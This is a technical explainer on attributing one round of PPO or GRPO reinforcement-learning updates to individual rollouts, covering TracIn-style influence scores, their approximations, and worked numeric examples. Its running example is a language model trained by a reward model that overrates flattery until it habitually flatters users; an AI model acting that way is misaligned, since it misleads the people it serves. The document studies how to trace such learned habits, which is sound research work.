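# Attributing a single PPO or GRPO update round to the rollouts in its buffer

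## How one training round works and why attribution stops at its edge

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In each situation, it assigns a probability to every possible action and samples one. In a control task, the policy might steer a simulated robot. In a language model, each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a whole response to a prompt is one episode. A rollout is one episode generated by the policy. Online reinforcement learning trains on these rollouts in rounds. In each round, the policy generates rollouts and is then updated on them, and the updated policy generates the rollouts for the next round.

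Developers often want to know where a model picked up a habit. If a chatbot tends to flatter its users after training, some of the rollouts presumably pushed it that way, and it would be useful to find them. Data attribution means tracing a model's behavior back to individual pieces of its training data. Because of how a round of online reinforcement learning works, most existing methods for this kind of training address only the narrower question of how one round's rollouts changed the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) within that round.

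### A round of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is among the most widely used algorithms of this kind. Schulman et al. (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a way to take several training steps on the same batch of experience without wrecking the policy.

A round starts by running a policy with parameters $\theta_k$ to fill a rollout buffer with the records the round will train on. In control tasks, a record is a single step. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) lists its contents as the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability the policy gave the action, and estimates of the state's value and the action's advantage. For language models, a record is usually a whole prompt-response pair.

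The advantage is an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's average in that situation. To get it, PPO trains a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward $V(s)$ still to come from a state $s$. Each step then has an error, the gap between what the critic predicted and what the next step showed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later reward count for less. The algorithm adds these errors up backwards from the end of the episode as $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much weight later errors get. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) describes a language-model version in which a reward model scores the response and a penalty lowers the score if the policy has drifted from a frozen reference copy. The critic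 starts out as the same language model, changed to output a single number.

With the advantages in place, the policy update can begin. PPO maximizes the average over records of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the probability that the current parameters $\theta$ give to the recorded action with the probability it had at collection time. The ratio equals 1 for every record at the start of the round. Raising $\rho_t$ increases the unclipped objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$.

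If an action has an advantage of +2 and its ratio has climbed to 1.3, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and raising the ratio further doesn't increase it, so the record stops contributing a gradient. If the advantage is −2 at the same ratio, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4. The minimum is now the unclipped −2.6, so the gradient still pushes the action's probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to overshoot but still allows corrections.

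Clipping matters because PPO makes several passes (epochs) over the buffer, splitting the records into minibatches and taking a gradient step on each. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though the second average is negative only because of one task. The full objective can also include an error term for the critic and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

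The clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at $\theta_k$, so in the first step of a round, each record pushes the log-probability of its action up or down in proportion to its advantage. Clipping starts to matter only as the parameters move away from $\theta_k$. When the last epoch ends, the current parameters become $\theta_{k+1}$, and the new policy fills a new buffer.

### GRPO's version of the advantage

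For a language model the critic is expensive, since it is typically another model of about the same size as the policy. DeepSeek researchers removed it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

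GRPO uses the group's mean reward in place of a critic to estimate the average reward the policy gets on a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with widely and narrowly spread rewards on a comparable scale. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and GRPO uses PPO's clipped objective. GRPO puts the penalty for drifting from the reference model directly in the objective, while PPO for language models puts it in the reward. In the DeepSeek run, each question got 64 responses and the policy took one update per collection stage, so a round need not involve many epochs.

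If one of four responses is correct, with reward 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With two correct out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one, reaching nearly +8 for one correct response in 64. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If all the rewards are equal, the numerator is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in *OR Else* (2026). Such a group contributes nothing to the update unless there is a separate drift penalty, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses this to explain why gradient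 size can mislead attribution. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation changes the +1.73 above to +1.5.

### Leave-one-out, influence functions and TracIn

Attribution needs a target function, which is any differentiable quantity whose change one wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular reply or a proxy for expected reward. The most direct measure of a record's influence is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in the target when training is repeated without that record. Measuring it for all $n$ records takes $n$ extra training runs, which is impractical for a large model.

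Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older statistical shortcut to machine learning. Instead of deleting a training example $z$, one works out how the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift if $z$ had slightly more weight $\varepsilon$ in the loss (the error measure that training minimizes):

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

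The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters move in that direction. Deleting $z$ is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, and the chain rule converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in the target. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 examples with the largest predicted influence, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ minimizes a smooth, strictly convex loss over a fixed set of examples. Neural networks already don't fully meet that assumption.

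TracIn drops the assumption about the minimum and follows training step by step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed it, and later papers often cite it under the name Pruthi. The derivation is short. Suppose training maximizes an objective $L$ by plain stochastic gradient steps, with learning rate $\eta$ and a minibatch $\mathcal B$ of $b$ records:

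$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j + \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{z \in \mathcal B} \nabla L(\theta_j, z)$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the target $f$:

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j)$$

Substituting the first line into the second yields

$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{z \in \mathcal B} \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z)$$

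Each term on the right-hand side is one record's share of the change. A record's TracIn score is the sum of its shares over all the steps that used it. A share is positive when the record's gradient points broadly in the direction that raises the target, and its size grows with the lengths of the record's gradient and the target's gradient.

The approximation's error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in test loss at each step. This is good evidence for single small steps in supervised learning, but weaker evidence for other settings. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while practical training mostly uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step, so the formula would have to change to match. Storing every intermediate state is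 impractical, so the usual version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints, which loses some accuracy.

TracIn is sometimes misread as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that most methods define influence by changing the training set, whereas TracIn takes the set as given and divides up the change that occurred. If the data contain two copies of the same example, deleting one may have almost no effect, but TracIn gives each copy a share. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, though it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what deleting a record would do.

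Sign conventions differ between papers. From here on, a positive score means that training on the record raised the target. If the target is the probability of a flattering reply, a record with a positive score made flattery more likely. Garima and colleagues also give helpful examples positive scores, but their target is a test loss, so a positive score means that training on the example lowered it. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so helpful examples get negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses Koh and Liang's sign, so helpful examples get positive scores.

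Some reinforcement learning papers write PPO as an objective to maximize and others as a loss to minimize, so their score formulas can differ in sign. Hu and colleagues maximize an objective, and their score is a plain product of gradients. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) minimizes a loss, so it puts a minus sign in front of the product. Shu and colleagues multiply the gradients of two losses, so the minus signs cancel. All three scores are positive for a helpful record, but copying one paper's formula into another's code could easily reverse the ranking.

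### Two routes from a rollout to the final policy

A rollout affects the final policy in two ways. Its gradient changes the parameters, and the updated parameters determine which rollouts the policy collects afterwards. Liu and colleagues call these the optimization effect and the sampling effect.

Suppose a language model gives one flattering answer in round 12 and the reward model scores it highly. The update makes flattery a little more common, so round 13's buffer contains a few more flattering answers, which also earn high rewards. This repeats over later rounds until flattery is a settled trait. The whole-run counterfactual is what the final model would have been like without that first answer, and working it out requires allowing every buffer from round 13 onwards to differ.

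Standard attribution methods don't account for this. In supervised learning, the leave-one-out effect relies on the other $n-1$ examples staying unchanged when one is removed, but here later data depend on the removed record. Influence functions are the least suitable, because there is no fixed dataset whose loss the final parameters minimize. One could still sum TracIn scores over all the rounds of a run, but the sum would take each later buffer as given. It would attribute the effect of the flattering answers in round 13 to those answers alone, and none of it to the round 12 answer that made them likely.

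Hu and colleagues considered these options in 2025 and set aside the whole-run question. They argued that retraining takes too much compute, that scores ignoring the second route could have errors that may compound exponentially over rounds, and that one can't simply differentiate through the second route because sampling is random and non-differentiable. They didn't measure the compounding. Their point about sampling is also weaker than it sounds, because the probability of sampling a token is differentiable even though the sampled token isn't, and Liu and colleagues later built an estimator on that fact. Choosing a more tractable problem seems sensible, but these arguments don't prove that whole-run attribution is hopeless.

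Attribution is tractable within a single round because the policy collects no new data between the round's first and last gradient steps. The records, their stored probabilities and their advantages are all set beforehand, so the buffer is a fixed dataset. Removing a record can therefore change only the path of the parameters, and the sampling effect is zero by construction. A leave-one-out test also becomes practical, because it requires returning to $\theta_k$, dropping the record and repeating one round of training instead of the whole run. In GRPO, the removed response helped set the advantages of the others in its group, so the buffer stays fixed only if those advantages are kept at their original values.

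Local attribution explains one round's parameter change by the records in that round's buffer, using a TracIn score adapted to PPO. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues describe the aim as finding the experience that most helps or harms the agent at its current stage of training. *BXRL* (2026) points out that an update may also help the agent collect better data in later rounds, which the method does not measure. Liu and colleagues found such cases in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where some samples that steadied the craft looked harmful over a short horizon but proved beneficial over a longer one.

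## What a one-round influence score computes

Computing local attribution scores requires choosing the unit to score, the quantity to explain, and a formula that links them. Hu and colleagues made these choices for PPO in control tasks and then carried them over to a language model. Their definitions are simple enough that one can work out by hand what a score measures at the start of a round.

### Records and targets

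Each record gets a score because it is the smallest piece of data PPO trains on. A 200-step episode in a control task therefore gets 200 scores, and it can contain both helpful and harmful steps. In the language-model experiment, all the tokens of a response share one score. Each score applies to the record as stored in the buffer, including its advantage estimate. If the policy takes the same action in the same state in two episodes that then go differently, the two records can have different advantages and different scores.

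Hu and colleagues define two target functions. The action target explains one decision, the choice of action $a$ in state $s$:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

One could use it to ask which records taught a simulated driver to slow down behind another car.

A toy case shows which records raise this target. Suppose there is one state with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the policy's only parameters are the two softmax logits. Let $p$ be the current probability of $a$. At the start of a round, a record of $a$ with advantage $\hat A$ scores $2(1-p)^2\hat A$, and a record of $b$ scores $-2p(1-p)\hat A$. So records where $a$ did better than average make $a$ more likely, and so do records where $b$ did worse than average. At $p = 0.5$ the two factors are the same size, 0.5. At $p = 0.9$ their sizes are 0.02 and 0.18, so the score for a record of the rarely tried $b$ is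 nine times as large as the score for a record of $a$ with an advantage of the same size.

The return target addresses the broader question of which records helped the policy earn reward. The natural choice would be the expected return, which is the average total reward of an episode under the current policy. Hu and colleagues give two reasons against it. The episodes come from the policy itself, so there is no fixed test set of the kind supervised learning has, and total rewards vary so much between episodes that the scores would be noisy. They use a stand-in:

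$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

A fixed reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ supplies the states and actions, and $\hat A^{\text{ref}}$ is the advantage estimate for that policy. The target rises when $\pi_\theta$ makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The target has the same form as the objective of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, with a baseline subtracted from the reward. In round $k$ the reference policy is the one at the start of the round, $\pi_{\theta_k}$. The buffer already holds a sample from that policy and the advantages, so it can also serve as the validation set. For language models, Hu and colleagues use a version that works on whole responses.

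The stand-in is most accurate close to $\theta_k$, where its gradient is an estimate of the gradient of expected return. Liu and colleagues likewise show that, with exact advantages, a small change in the stand-in tracks the change in expected return. Farther from $\theta_k$, the logarithm distorts the stand-in. Lowering the probability of a below-average action from 0.1 to 0.001 raises that record's term in the stand-in by about 4.6 times the size of the action's advantage. Lowering it again to 0.00001 raises the term by the same amount, even though an action the policy almost never takes can hardly affect the return.

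### The score and its shortcut

The one-round influence score of record $z_i$ is a TracIn sum over the steps of the round that used it:

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in \mathcal B_j} \nabla f(\theta_{k,j}) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_{k,j}, z_i)$$

Here $\theta_{k,j}$ denotes the parameters after $j$ steps of round $k$, $\mathcal B_j$ is the minibatch for the next step, and $L$ is the PPO objective for a single record. Hu and colleagues omit the factor $\eta/b$, the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. The omission doesn't change the ranking, because the factor is the same for every record in the round, but the factor is needed to predict how far the target moves.

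Computing this sum exactly takes a lot of computation. In the control tasks, the buffer holds 2,048 records, each minibatch holds 64, and PPO makes 10 passes, so the round has 320 gradient steps, and each record takes part in 10 of them. The exact sum requires running the whole round, then recomputing the return target's gradient over the buffer at each of the 320 intermediate points. Anyone who wants to drop harmful records before training on them would then have to discard that round and train again.

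For their filtering method, Hu and colleagues instead evaluate both gradients once, at the starting parameters:

$$I_i \approx \nabla f(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_k, z_i)$$

This version is available before the round takes its first step.

Even one evaluation of the score takes a lot of memory. Training code normally produces one gradient for the whole minibatch, but the score needs a separate gradient for each record, or one number per record per parameter. Hu and colleagues' experiment uses a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and a buffer of 256 records, so storing every full gradient would take about 690 billion numbers, or 1.4 terabytes at two bytes each.

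They avoid this with the "ghost dot product". *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced it, borrowing the idea from a method that computes the lengths of individual gradients in privacy-preserving training. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) sets out the algebra. For each record $i$, a layer of the network has an input vector $a_i$ and an error vector $\delta_i$ that backpropagation sends back to it. The record's gradient for the layer's weight matrix is the outer product $\delta_i a_i^\top$. The inner product of two such matrices, one for record $i$ and one for a validation example $v$, splits into two small products:

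$$\langle \delta_i a_i^\top,\ \delta_v a_v^\top\rangle = (\delta_i \cdot \delta_v)\,(a_i \cdot a_v)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of 1,000-entry vectors replace the inner product of two matrices with a million entries each. Adding the results over all such layers gives the full inner product exactly, without forming any individual gradient. In Hu and colleagues' control tasks, scoring took 0.11 to 0.25 seconds per round, while the gradient steps of a standard round took 2 to 5 seconds.

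### What the return score measures at the start of a round

Scoring once at $\theta_k$ makes the return score easy to analyze. The algebra below uses Hu and colleagues' definitions and made-up example numbers, and isn't a result from their paper.

At $\theta_k$ every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, and record $i$'s policy gradient is

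$$g_i = \hat A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

With the buffer as its own validation set, the return target is the average of $\hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ over the same $n$ records. Its gradient at $\theta_k$ is the batch average $\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i$, so

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \bar g$$

A record's score measures how much its push on the parameters agrees with the average push across the buffer. The score is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The calculation uses nothing from outside the buffer.

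Adding up the scores gives

$$\sum_i I_i = n\,|\bar g|^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so unless the gradients cancel exactly, the positive scores outweigh the negative ones in every round, including a round that makes the policy worse. This score therefore can't identify a whole buffer as harmful.

The score also can't detect harm that most of the buffer contributes to. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery, and most of the responses with positive advantages are flattering. The batch's average gradient then pushes the policy towards flattery. Flattering responses get positive scores, and the few records that push against flattery get the lowest scores, so a filter would delete them. Detecting this kind of harm requires a target from outside the buffer, such as a separate validation set.

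Hu and colleagues raise a version of this problem. Attribution in supervised learning usually relies on clean validation data, but their validation data has the same advantage errors as the training data. They reply that the combined signal is fairly robust even when individual records are noisy, and that if PPO's update on the buffer works, the target built from that buffer is reliable too. This is a reasonable answer for scattered errors, such as noise in the critic's estimates, which tend to cancel in an average, but not for errors that all point the same way. If the reward model favors flattery, for example, a PPO update that succeeds by that model's standard may make the policy more flattering.

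Each record also agrees with itself, because $\bar g$ includes $g_i$:

$$I_i = \frac{|g_i|^2}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \neq i} g_i \cdot g_j$$

The first term is never negative, so it can make a record look somewhat more helpful than it is. Its weight falls as the buffer grows, but it can still matter when a record has an unusually long gradient, for example because of a very large advantage, or when the records' gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, which makes the products between different records small.

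The scores depend on the critic much more than the update does. In the earlier case with two actions, $p = 0.5$ and the buffer holds one record for each action. Action $a$ earned a reward of 1 and $b$ earned 0. If the critic predicted 0.5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, both gradients are (0.25, −0.25), and both records score 0.125. If the critic predicted −1, the advantages are +2 and +1, and the gradients are (1, −1) and (−0.5, 0.5). The average gradient is still (0.25, −0.25), so the policy's first step is the same, but the record of $a$ now scores 0.5 and the record of $b$ scores −0.25. A constant error in the critic has changed the record of $b$ from helpful to harmful.

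The negative score is accurate, because with that critic the record of $b$ pushes the policy towards the worse action. But the score depends on the critic as well as the record, so it doesn't measure the quality of the action alone.

### A buffer of four records

An example with four records and two parameters is small enough to check by hand. The average of the four gradients below is $\bar g = (0.5, 0.625)$.

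| Record | Gradient $g_i$ | Score $g_i \cdot \bar g$ | Part from itself | Part from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.1875 | 0.3125 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The scores sum to 2.5625, which equals $4|\bar g|^2$, as the identity requires. Record 1 has the second-highest score, but all of it comes from the dot product of its gradient with itself, because the other three gradients sum to (0, 2.5), which is orthogonal to record 1's gradient.

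If the policy takes one step on the whole buffer with a step size of 0.1, the target rises by $0.1\,|\bar g|^2 \approx 0.0641$ to first order. Dropping record 3, the only one with a negative score, raises this gain to 0.0688 if the remaining gradients are still divided by 4. The increase of 0.0047 is record 3's score times $-0.1/4$, so the score gives the effect of this kind of removal exactly to first order.

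If the code instead divides by 3, the number of remaining records, the gain is 0.0917. Most of the extra gain comes from giving those records more weight, which makes the step longer.

The choice of divisor also affects which records count as harmful, though not how the records rank. With a fixed divisor, dropping a record raises the gain if its score is below zero. When the code averages over the remaining records, dropping a record raises the gain if its score is below the buffer's average, which here is 0.6406. Record 4 scores 0.625, so dropping it lowers the gain to 0.0484 with the fixed divisor but raises it slightly, to 0.0646, when the code averages over the remaining records.

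Which case applies depends on the training code. If a filtered round keeps the same minibatch size and number of passes, it takes fewer steps, and each step still averages over the same number of records. To first order, the total movement over one pass is the sum of the remaining gradients times $\eta/b$. This matches the fixed-divisor case, so zero is the natural threshold. Hu and colleagues' filtered rounds spend less time on gradient steps, which fits this case.

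The same four records can illustrate shared harm. Suppose the critic got the sign of the advantage wrong for records 1 and 2, so their correct gradients are (−2, 0) and (−1, −1). The correct average is then (−1, 0.125). Against this average, the stored gradients of records 1 and 2 score −2 and −0.875, and record 3 scores 1.0625, the highest of the four. A filter that scored records against the buffer's own average would have deleted record 3, the most useful one. Only half of the records are wrong, but they have the longest gradients, so they set the direction of the average.

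### The counterfactual and the approximations

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that influence estimators often disagree because they estimate different quantities, a more fundamental cause than approximation error. Influence is fully defined only when one specifies the behavior, the change to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. For a one-round score, the natural choice is to return to $\theta_k$, remove record $i$, and repeat the round on the other records with their stored advantages and log-probabilities and the same minibatch order. According to the score, this would change the target at the end of the round by about $-\frac{\eta}{b} I_i$.

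Removing a record can mean different things. Liu and colleagues remove one use of a record from one minibatch and leave its other uses in place, whereas dropping the record from a round with 10 passes removes all 10 uses. Whether the score counts a record's effect on the critic also depends on the definition. If the policy and the critic are separate networks, neither target depends on the critic's parameters, so the score leaves out the record's effect on the critic, even though the critic will help set the next round's advantages.

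The score uses TracIn's first-order approximation, which is accurate only for short steps. The summed score at least recomputes the gradients at each step, while the shortcut uses the gradients at $\theta_k$ for the whole round.

**Ignored curvature.** When a record nudges the parameters, the later steps react to the nudge. Liu and colleagues derive this reaction to first order. Suppose a record enters step $l$ of a round whose last step is $M-1$. Its nudge reaches the end of the round as

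$$(I - \eta H_{M-1})\cdots(I - \eta H_{l+1})\;\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla L(\theta_{k,l}, z_i)$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian of the minibatch's average loss at step $j$. The one-round score replaces every factor in brackets with the identity matrix, which assumes that later steps leave the nudge unchanged. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the nudge by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h = 0.01$, a nudge from the first of 320 steps shrinks to about 4% of its size, while a nudge from the last step keeps its full size. If $\eta h = 0.001$, about 73% of the first nudge remains. Where the curvature is negative, nudges grow.

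The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Hu and colleagues used in five of their six control tasks. They used Adam for the sixth, a two-legged walking robot, and for the language model. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a record's gradient is (1, −0.1) and the target's gradient is (1, 2). The plain product is 0.8, so the record looks helpful. If the typical gradient sizes are 1 and 0.05, Adam turns the record's push into roughly (1, −2), and the product becomes −3. Adam also carries momentum between steps, so a record affects steps that didn't include it. Even in the SGD runs, Hu and colleagues capped the length of each minibatch gradient at 0.5, so the size of a step can depend on all the records in the minibatch.

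**Later passes and clipping.** No record is clipped at $\theta_k$, but some will be later. If the ratio of a record with a positive advantage rises above 1.2 in the second pass, the record stops contributing a gradient until the ratio falls back. The shortcut still counts it as though it contributed equally in all 10 passes. The summed score handles this correctly along the path that training took, since the record's gradient is zero at the clipped steps. But removing a different record might keep the ratio below 1.2 and the gradient nonzero, and a first-order formula can't predict that change. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by basing their filtering method on a version of PPO that penalizes drift from the old policy instead of clipping.

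The identity $I_i = g_i \cdot \bar g$ also holds only at $\theta_k$. After the first step, the PPO objective weights each record's gradient by its ratio and drops clipped records, but the return target does neither.

**Group effects.** Scores add up across records, but the effects of removing records don't. Suppose two records each push a single parameter up by 1 from a starting value of 0, and the target is $-(\theta-1)^2$. The slope at the start is 2, so each record scores +2, and the predicted drop in the target is 2 for removing either record and 4 for removing both. With both records, the parameter ends at 2 and the target is −1. With only one, the parameter ends at 1 and the target is 0, so removing one record raises the target by 1. Removing both leaves the target at −1. The steps here are deliberately large, and shorter steps would reduce the error. Hu and colleagues found that dropping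 every record with a negative score often worked less well than dropping only some of them, and suspected non-additive effects were the reason.

### Tests of similar estimators on fixed datasets

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured several of these errors in supervised learning. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions. In each setting, they randomly sampled 50 to 200 training examples. For each example, they removed it from a single update, replayed the rest of training, and recorded the change in held-out loss. They compared the estimated ranking of the examples with the actual one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

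Their two estimators differ only in the optimizer the formula assumes. Both include the curvature factors that Hu and colleagues' one-round score leaves out, so they should match the counterfactual more closely.

| Model | Trained with | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | SGD | 0.01 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Small digit network | SGD | 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.047 |
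| Small digit network | SGD | 0.0001 | 0.939 | 0.447 |
| Small digit network | AdamW | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit network | AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | AdamW | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | AdamW | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | AdamW | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW is a common variant of Adam. In each row, the formula that matches the optimizer ranks examples better, and in the language-model rows the SGD formula gets only about half the correlation of the matching one. The SGD approximation in Hu and colleagues' language-model experiment may therefore be inaccurate. For the digit network trained with SGD, the matching formula ranks examples almost perfectly at a low learning rate and rather poorly at a high one. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for their SGD tasks, which lies between the first two rows, but learning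 rates aren't comparable across such different problems, so the table doesn't give an expected accuracy for those tasks.

The study uses plain TracIn only to choose training data for Llama 3.2-1B. Its average result was the worst of four methods in all eight comparisons, though sometimes by a small margin.

The most encouraging finding for local attribution comes from Deng and colleagues' digit experiments. When few steps remained between an example's use and the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly, even at learning rates where its scores over the full run were noisy. This finding applies more naturally to rounds of one or a few steps, and some rounds are longer than the full runs in that study. Deng and colleagues' digit runs lasted 78 steps and their Llama runs 64, while Hu and colleagues' control rounds last 320 steps and their language-model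 rounds last 1,024 (256 records, minibatches of one, four passes). Deng and colleagues also caution that they didn't test reinforcement learning.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the top-scoring examples are related to the behavior in question, which is closer to what a developer would want from attribution. They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of text, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. After confirming that only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence estimates picked the sentences out. One of their three estimators compares gradients with no curvature correction, much like TracIn. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the target property, and the proportion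 that did varied with the property, the size of the model and the estimator.

By the same logic, a response with a high score for flattery needn't look flattering to a human reader. Sindlinger and colleagues rescaled all gradients to the same length so that a few very long ones wouldn't dominate the ranking, but Hu and colleagues' score keeps the original lengths. Keeping them makes sense for predicting an update, because SGD moves farther on a longer gradient, but it means that records with extreme advantages can fill the top and bottom of the ranking.

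Hu and colleagues concede that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". They attribute this partly to TracIn but mainly to the circular dependence between the policy and its data. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of gradient products. The circularity is a good reason not to read the score as a whole-run counterfactual. It doesn't arise within one round, so the counterfactual there is clear enough to test a score against.

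## How the score changes under GRPO

PPO's critic estimates a baseline for each record, whereas GRPO computes its baseline from the group of responses to the same prompt. A GRPO response therefore affects the update through its own gradient and through the advantages of the rest of its group. Removing a response can mean deleting its gradient while keeping the other advantages fixed, or deleting its gradient and recomputing the other advantages without that response. These two definitions can give influence estimates with opposite signs.

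### Removing one response from a group of four

Take the group from earlier, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 and advantages of +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Let $v_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s average token log-probability. At the start of the round, the group's average gradient is

$$\tfrac14\big(1.73\,v_1 - 0.58\,(v_2+v_3+v_4)\big) = 0.43\,(v_1 - \bar v_F)$$

where $\bar v_F$ is the average over the three failures. The update pushes the policy towards the success and away from the average failure.

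Suppose a developer deletes the success and keeps the advantages fixed. Each of the three failures still has an advantage of −0.58, so the group still pushes the policy away from them, even though their rewards were below the group mean only because the deleted success raised that mean. If the developer recomputes the advantages instead, the remaining rewards are all 0, so their advantages are also 0 and the group contributes nothing.

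Deleting a failure has a smaller effect. With fixed advantages, the other three responses keep +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. Recomputing the advantages gives +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, because one success is less unusual among three responses than among four.

The difference usually shrinks in larger groups. If 32 of 64 responses succeed, deleting one success and recomputing the advantages changes the failures' advantages only from −1 to about −0.98. But if only one of the 64 succeeds, deleting it still removes the group's entire contribution.

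### What the inner product estimates

A gradient inner product estimates a response's effect with the advantages held fixed. It measures how the target changes with the weight on that response's loss term, and GRPO code treats the advantages as constants when it computes gradients. Liu and colleagues also hold advantages fixed in their PPO estimator, which lowers the weight of one record's loss term and leaves the other terms in that minibatch unchanged.

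*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) studies this problem outside reinforcement learning. If an example also appears in other examples' loss terms, changing the weight on its own term does not amount to removing it. One of the paper's cases is a search-ranking model whose loss splits into one term per query but not one per item, because the items in a list are ranked against each other. GRPO's loss likewise splits by prompt but not by response. The paper replaces the derivative with respect to the weight with a finite difference, which for GRPO would mean comparing the group's gradient with and without the response.

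At the start of a round, this comparison takes little compute. Let $u_i = \nabla f \cdot v_i$, which measures how much making response $i$ more likely would raise the target. The plain score is proportional to $\hat A_i u_i$. Once the code has every $u_i$, it can leave out any one response, recompute the advantages of the others, and sum the new products $\hat A_j u_j$ without further backpropagation. It has to store $u_i$ itself, because $u_i$ can't be recovered from $\hat A_i u_i$ when the response's reward equals the group mean and the product is zero.

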